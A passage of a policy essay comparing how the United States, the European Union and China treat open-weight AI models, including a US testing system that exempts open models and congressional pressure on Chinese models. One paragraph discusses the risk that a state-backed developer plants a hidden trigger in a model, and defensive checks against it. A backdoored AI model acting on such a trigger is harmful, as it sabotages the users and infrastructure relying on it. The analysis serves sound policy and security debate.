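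The Next Web points out that when Anthropic objected to the order against Fable 5 in June, it argued, as the letter does, that a restriction takes an ability away only from people who follow the rules.

### What the United States tests, and what it exempts

In early June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release. They showed it to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a developer would give the government 30 days to review a model, and would limit and record employees' access during that time. The system covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, and does not restrict open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption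 for open models, citing three people familiar with the policy.

Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 are therefore outside the system. Even without the exemption they would be outside it in practice, because the system relies on developers wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. An adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says that restricting the use of Chinese models is a separate fight, still under negotiation. The exemption may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials said at the August meeting they were considering whether to include open models. The text was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know.

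The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. A testing system limited to state-of-the-art models would already leave out most open models, because they are weaker than the best closed ones. The exemption makes a difference only when an open model is good enough to qualify, which is when a test before release would be most useful. The government has chosen to test closed models, which developers can withdraw. Competition with China is a more likely reason for the exemption. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai suggests that leaving out open models helps the United States spread its technology quickly and attract developers.

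### The campaign against Chinese models

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese models. The committees found that these models are widely used because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading models, and because no American open model competes at the same price. They also accused Chinese developers of relying on abilities extracted from American models, and the Chinese state of trying to make other countries dependent.

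Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that in August, 60% of the American demand passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. Uren adds that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, and its records leave out companies that run models on their own machines.

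The committees compare Chinese AI with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to replace. The comparison exaggerates how much users of open weights depend on the supplier. Moonshot can't switch off a downloaded copy of Kimi, and changing models is usually far easier than replacing a phone network. Cursor has told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models. Users depend on Chinese companies mostly for future versions, which the companies could stop publishing or start charging for.

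The risk of a hidden flaw is a better reason for caution. The report warns that ordinary tests may miss some differences in how Chinese models behave. Uren finds this vague, since any AI system might have problems that are hard to detect. He is right that the warning doesn't show Chinese models are worse, but a rival state has more reason than a domestic supplier to plant a hidden trigger in software that runs a power station. DoorDash told the committees that it checks the model files and treats everything the models produce as untrusted, which is sensible whoever made them.

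Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the two chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, government contracts and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Federal civilian agencies already had to exclude DeepSeek. The chairmen did not propose a general ban on private companies using Chinese models.

The Trump administration has discussed a milder measure, requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage the use of such models without new restrictions, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The requirement could also have embarrassed the government, since one federal website had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. Airbnb, a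 likely target, said it runs its few Chinese models through American providers that keep its data separate, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

None of this was settled by early December. Both chairmen are Republicans, and Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department had also issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries.

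### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers of open models from some of the technical documentation that others must provide, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

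Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that amount, so volunteer networks remain well below the threshold. The threshold could also miss a model that gained dangerous abilities with little compute through distillation, although the European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code for complying with the Act states that open models are difficult to monitor after release. The code encourages developers to put more work into safeguards before release and to warn those who build on their models.

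China's Interim Measures of 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Özcan and colleagues explain that the measures apply to both open and closed models, but mainly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing for unexpected dangerous abilities. They largely don't cover a company that only publishes weights for people abroad. The State Council, China's cabinet, has also encouraged open-source AI, including in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. That fits the committees' claim that the state supports open release, but the companies also have commercial reasons for it. Giving a model away helps a newcomer win users from established competitors, as Meta and Mistral have also found.

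### How much of this is about safety?

It is useful to ask whether a rule would change if the same model came from another country, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous whether Moonshot or Meta published it. Europe's computing threshold would stay the same, and so would Amodei's proposal to test all capable models. The disclosure plan would change, because it would tell Airbnb's customers where a model came from but not what it could do.

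A model's nationality can matter for security when the danger is sabotage or spying, so there is a reasonable case for keeping Chinese models out of military networks and power stations. That case doesn't extend to a chatbot that answers questions about holiday bookings, where the committees mainly worry that American companies will lose customers and influence. A cheap American open model would address that worry without making open weights any safer.

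The United States has therefore chosen its policy on open models mostly for reasons of trade and rivalry, though safety plays a larger part in its testing of closed ones. The case made in the July letter is also mostly economic, and Anthropic combines a real safety argument with a plan to keep China behind. If American companies produce a leading open model, Washington will have even more reason to exempt it from testing.
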